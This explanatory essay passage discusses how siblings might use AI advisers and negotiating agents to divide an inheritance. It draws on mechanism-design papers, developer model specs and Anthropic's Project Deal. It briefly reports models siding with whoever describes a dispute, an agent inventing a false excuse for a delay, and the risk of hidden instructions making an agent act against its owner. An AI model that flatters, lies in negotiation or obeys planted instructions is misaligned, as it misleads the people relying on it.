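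There are two exceptions. If each sibling likes a number of weeks less the farther it is from their favorite, the adviser can take the middle request instead of the average. That gives 15 weeks, and Anna cannot lower it by asking for three. Payments can also reward honesty, as they do in second-price auctions, the basis for pricing the Winsor silver. Fickinger and colleagues set both exceptions aside because they were interested in robots that perform complicated tasks without money changing hands. Heirs can use these methods for some questions, but the first cannot settle who gets the piano because the possible answers have no middle.

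### Making a false answer costly

The remedy in both papers is to learn from behavior that has consequences for the person. A sibling can fake a draft calendar without losing anything. If each sibling had to run the cottage for a year by their own calendar, Anna could mislead the adviser only by giving up nine weeks of rent that she wanted.

Formally, each person now maximizes

β × (reward from their own behavior) + (reward from the machine's decision)

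where β measures how much the consequences of their own behavior matter compared with the machine's decision. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. If β is 11, misleading the machine costs at least 11 and gains at most 10, so everyone should be honest. The follow-up paper calls procedures of this kind collegial.

A smaller β can help too. Suppose the three siblings vote on whether to keep, rent or sell the cottage, with ties broken at random. Anna values these options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and expects Ben to vote for renting and Clara for selling. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. Voting to rent gives her 0.4, so she misreports her preference. But if each sibling also has to live with their own choice for a while, and β is 1, voting honestly is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to her and voting to rent is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she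 should vote honestly. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues calculate that this change reduces the proportion of preferences open to such manipulation from a third to a ninth.

They also apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist comments less than a day after Microsoft released it there in 2016. They suggest that users would have had more to lose by supplying extreme examples if Tay had learned from their work accounts.

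This is hard to apply to an estate, which a family usually divides only once. In the papers' simulation, the person who could gain by misleading the machine behaved honestly only when β was above 100, and a family can't try each possible division a hundred times. What the siblings did before the death is better evidence than what they tell a chatbot afterward, because messages are easier to fake and the siblings weren't trying to impress an adviser back then. A brother who spent ten summers repairing the cottage probably does care about it. But a sister who lived abroad and couldn't afford the airfare would look indifferent even if she cared.

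Behavior also tends to reveal only people's favorites. Suppose one heir values keeping, renting and selling a house at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Renting has the highest total, 0.8, but neither heir would ever choose it. The follow-up paper proposes rewarding people for each option only the first time they choose it, so that they move on to their second favorite. For these two heirs, that method would choose renting only about 30% of the time, because it relies partly on chance and gives more weight to favorites. A mediator could ask both heirs whether they would accept renting.

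### Three siblings, one user

Companies that develop language models publish rules about whose instructions the models should follow. Most of these rules deal with conflicts between a company that builds an app and a person who uses it, not with conflicts within a family.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by the app developer's instructions and then the user's. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This works well when one person changes her mind. But suppose Marc types, on an account the family shares, that any proposal must let him stay in the house, and an hour later Elena types that it must assume a sale. Read literally, the rule favors Elena until Marc repeats his instruction. Each message is labeled with the sender's role, such as developer or user, but not with which user sent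 it.

OpenAI has updated the document several times since then. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the update of October 29, 2026, describes guidance reorganized around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. That value is hard to apply when three people intend different things. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

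Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The model's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build services with the model, and the users. Other people's interests still count, but the model doesn't act for them. The chapter on helpfulness generally favors operators over users in a conflict, but it doesn't rank one user above another.

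Under these rules, a person's role in the conversation matters more than who they are. If Marc, as executor, sets up a family assistant and writes its standing instructions, he is the operator and his sisters are users. He could limit the assistant to questions about the inventory and accounts, but he could not properly tell it to hide the $510,000 appraisal from Julia, because the model shouldn't follow an operator's instruction to withhold information from users in ways that damage their interests. By default, the assistant should also tell users when it can't discuss something, so Julia would at least know to ask someone else.

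These statements describe what the companies intend. The introduction to the online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that the model's behavior may not always match them. A developer of an inheritance app could add more specific rules, such as one that stops any sibling from changing an agreed fact without the other two. Siblings who share an ordinary account have no such protection unless they write the rules themselves, and even then any of them could type different instructions.

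### Asking a chatbot for a fair division

Even if the siblings agree on what to ask, a language model may not divide things as they would. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several models' divisions were equitable, were envy-free, and made the worst-off person as well off as possible. The models' divisions did not match people's preferences. People tend to favor equitable divisions, as they did in Herreiner and Puppe's experiment, so a model that follows another criterion could propose a division that is defensible in theory but that the family dislikes.

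Hosseini and Khanna also found that the models failed to use money to reduce inequality. Suppose Anna and Ben inherit a painting, a vase and $10,000 in cash, and both value the painting at $30,000 and the vase at $22,000. If Anna takes the painting and $1,000, and Ben takes the vase and $9,000, each gets a share worth $31,000.

| Division | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Painting to Anna, vase to Ben, cash split evenly | $35,000 | $27,000 |
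| Same objects, $1,000 to Anna and $9,000 to Ben | $31,000 | $31,000 |

A model that splits the cash evenly leaves Ben $8,000 behind. The split might look fair to both of them because each item, taken by itself, seems to have been treated sensibly. For a family with one house and some savings, dividing the inheritance is mostly a matter of using cash to offset objects of unequal value.

Some models behaved very differently when they chose from a list of divisions than when they proposed their own. The same model might give a family one answer to "How should we divide this?" and another to "Which of these four divisions is fairest?" If Marc writes the list and every option leaves him the house, the model can't correct for that, however fairly it reasons. An ordinary program could write the list instead. Three heirs can divide six objects in only 729 ways, so the program could check them all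 and keep those that pass a chosen test. The model could then explain how those divisions differ.

The paper dates from February 2025, and later models may handle cash better. But Han and colleagues' pirate experiment showed that more advanced models aren't necessarily closer to people's judgments.

### Three private conversations

The siblings may prefer to consult the chatbot separately, and each will then describe the dispute from their own side. Cheng and colleagues tested language models on both sides of the same conflict and found that the models tended to side with whoever was describing it. Two siblings could therefore each believe that an impartial adviser had agreed with them.

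The siblings can come to expect different amounts even if the chatbot never flatters anyone. Suppose Marc cared for their mother for four years, work that would have cost $60,000. He lived in her house during that time without paying rent, which would have come to $72,000. Elena lent their mother $30,000 for a new roof and never got it back. The law may not recognize all of these claims, but the siblings could agree to count them. Marc is keeping the $480,000 house and has to pay his sisters, and the amounts the chatbot suggests depend on which of these facts it has been given.

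| Facts the adviser counts | Marc pays Julia | Marc pays Elena | Left for Marc |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Marc's care | $140,000 | $140,000 | $200,000 |
| Marc's free housing | $184,000 | $184,000 | $112,000 |
| Elena's loan | $150,000 | $180,000 | $150,000 |
| All three | $154,000 | $184,000 | $142,000 |

Suppose Marc mentions only his care, Julia only the free housing and Elena only her loan. Marc then expects $200,000, Julia $184,000 and Elena $180,000, which is $84,000 more than the house is worth. Before these conversations, Julia would have accepted $130,000 and Marc would have paid her up to $160,000. Now he offers $140,000 and she wants $184,000, even though nobody lied and every calculation was correct.

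Developers' rules address part of this. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help if Julia claims that the law gives her half the house. It would help less if she leaves out a fact, such as Marc's four years of care, because there is no false statement to correct.

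A good private adviser would ask Julia what Marc would say. Julia can also repeat the researchers' test by opening a new conversation and telling the story as Marc, in the first person and as persuasively as she can. If the chatbot agrees with Marc, she should give less weight to its agreement with her.

### An agent for each heir

Some people may want their AI adviser to do the bargaining too. Anthropic tried this with real belongings in December 2025 and published the results as *Project Deal* (2026). Claude asked 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted items on the office messaging system, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone. In the one market whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth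 just over $4,000, and the employees met afterward to exchange the goods.

Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers from the company that makes the model, so other people might be less enthusiastic. The interviews also lasted less than ten minutes and left out useful details. One agent, for example, bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. With so little information, an heir's agent could use her bargaining power to get a desk she has no room for.

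Another agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, apologized for a delay by inventing a story about moving into a new home. That lie did no harm, but if Marc's agent invented a mortgage offer or a rival buyer, his sisters might accept less and later ask a court to undo the agreement.

Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests. An agent that follows this rule wouldn't lie to Julia about the appraisal, but it wouldn't have to warn her that $130,000 is low, so she would need her own agent to tell her.

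### The sellers who didn't notice

Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, every employee had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. The employees didn't know which model represented them.

Participants with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, $20.05. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

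Opus sold to Haiku at an average price of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Part of that gap may come from differences in the items traded, so the comparisons of the same item are better evidence.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages can hide problems, because deals that seem unfair to the buyer cancel out deals that seem unfair to the seller. Satisfaction ratings don't have this weakness, and they also showed no statistically significant difference.

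The survey also asked participants to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. Some of the 11 may have had good reasons, since a person who gets the snowboard he wants may not mind overpaying by $3. Heirs bargaining over a house would have more reason to look closely at the price, but they would have no second market to compare it with.

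Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they started with higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that other research has found partly different results. Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that model size affects negotiating ability, but Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that the way people instruct their agents affects how well the agents do.

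It is hard to say how large the gap between models would be in an estate. An appraisal that everyone has seen limits how far the price of a house can drift, but jewelry and furniture have no such limit. The office market also had competition, which can protect a weak seller because another buyer may bid more if the first offer is too low. Julia has only one likely buyer for her third of the house, the man who lives there.

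The three siblings could agree to use the same model and have the estate pay for it. That would be cheap compared with the $30,000 difference between Julia's lowest price and her share. The result might still be unequal if one sibling gives better instructions, as Imas and colleagues' work suggests.

### Secrets, cost and responsibility

A shared adviser works best when the siblings have nothing to hide from one another. Everyone can read the same conversation, check its assumptions and object to its mistakes. But Julia can't ask it whether she should accept $130,000 without revealing to the others that she might. A private side conversation with the same system would solve this only if the company kept the two conversations separate.

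Julia can ask a private agent questions, but once it starts negotiating, others may try to get her lowest price out of it. Anthropic warns that people might get an agent to reveal information it shouldn't, or plant hidden instructions that make it act against its owner. Julia could protect herself by not telling the agent her lowest price and having it bring her every offer. This is slower than the office market, but it leaves her free to change her mind and fits a principle OpenAI added to its Model Spec in September 2025, that an agent should act only within limits the user has agreed to.

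Neither arrangement costs much compared with hiring three lawyers. The larger burden is the time a family spends answering questions and checking the results. Private agents may save some of that time by negotiating over small items. A family might reasonably let them settle who gets the garden tools, but discuss the house in person.

The two arrangements are prone to different biases. A shared adviser gets most of its information from the sibling who types the most, which may be Marc, since he has the documents, the house and perhaps more free evenings. Private agents don't have this problem, since each is supposed to favor its owner. But if all three run on the same model, they will probably share its errors, such as a mistake about the law on caregiving. One sibling could use a different model or pay a lawyer for an hour to check the result, but that could make the siblings' bargaining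 strength unequal again.

If an executor chose a shared adviser, responsibility for a bad result is clearer, because the executor still owes duties to the other heirs. If three siblings each use a private agent and the agents reach a bad agreement, each sibling authorized only one agent, and nobody was responsible for the whole agreement. Anthropic says that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". A written record helps in both cases. The siblings could agree that it will include every offer and the reasons given for it, but not anyone's private instructions.

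The siblings can also use both arrangements, but the order matters. If each takes private advice before they compare facts, the shares they expect will add up to $564,000 from a $480,000 house. They can instead start with a shared adviser to list the care, the free housing and the loan, then each take that list to a private adviser and ask what to do about it. All three private advisers then start from the last row of the table, and Julia can still keep her lowest price to herself. Where the siblings disagree, the list can include both figures. If Marc values his care at $60,000 and Julia values it at $30,000, the difference changes her payment by $10,000.
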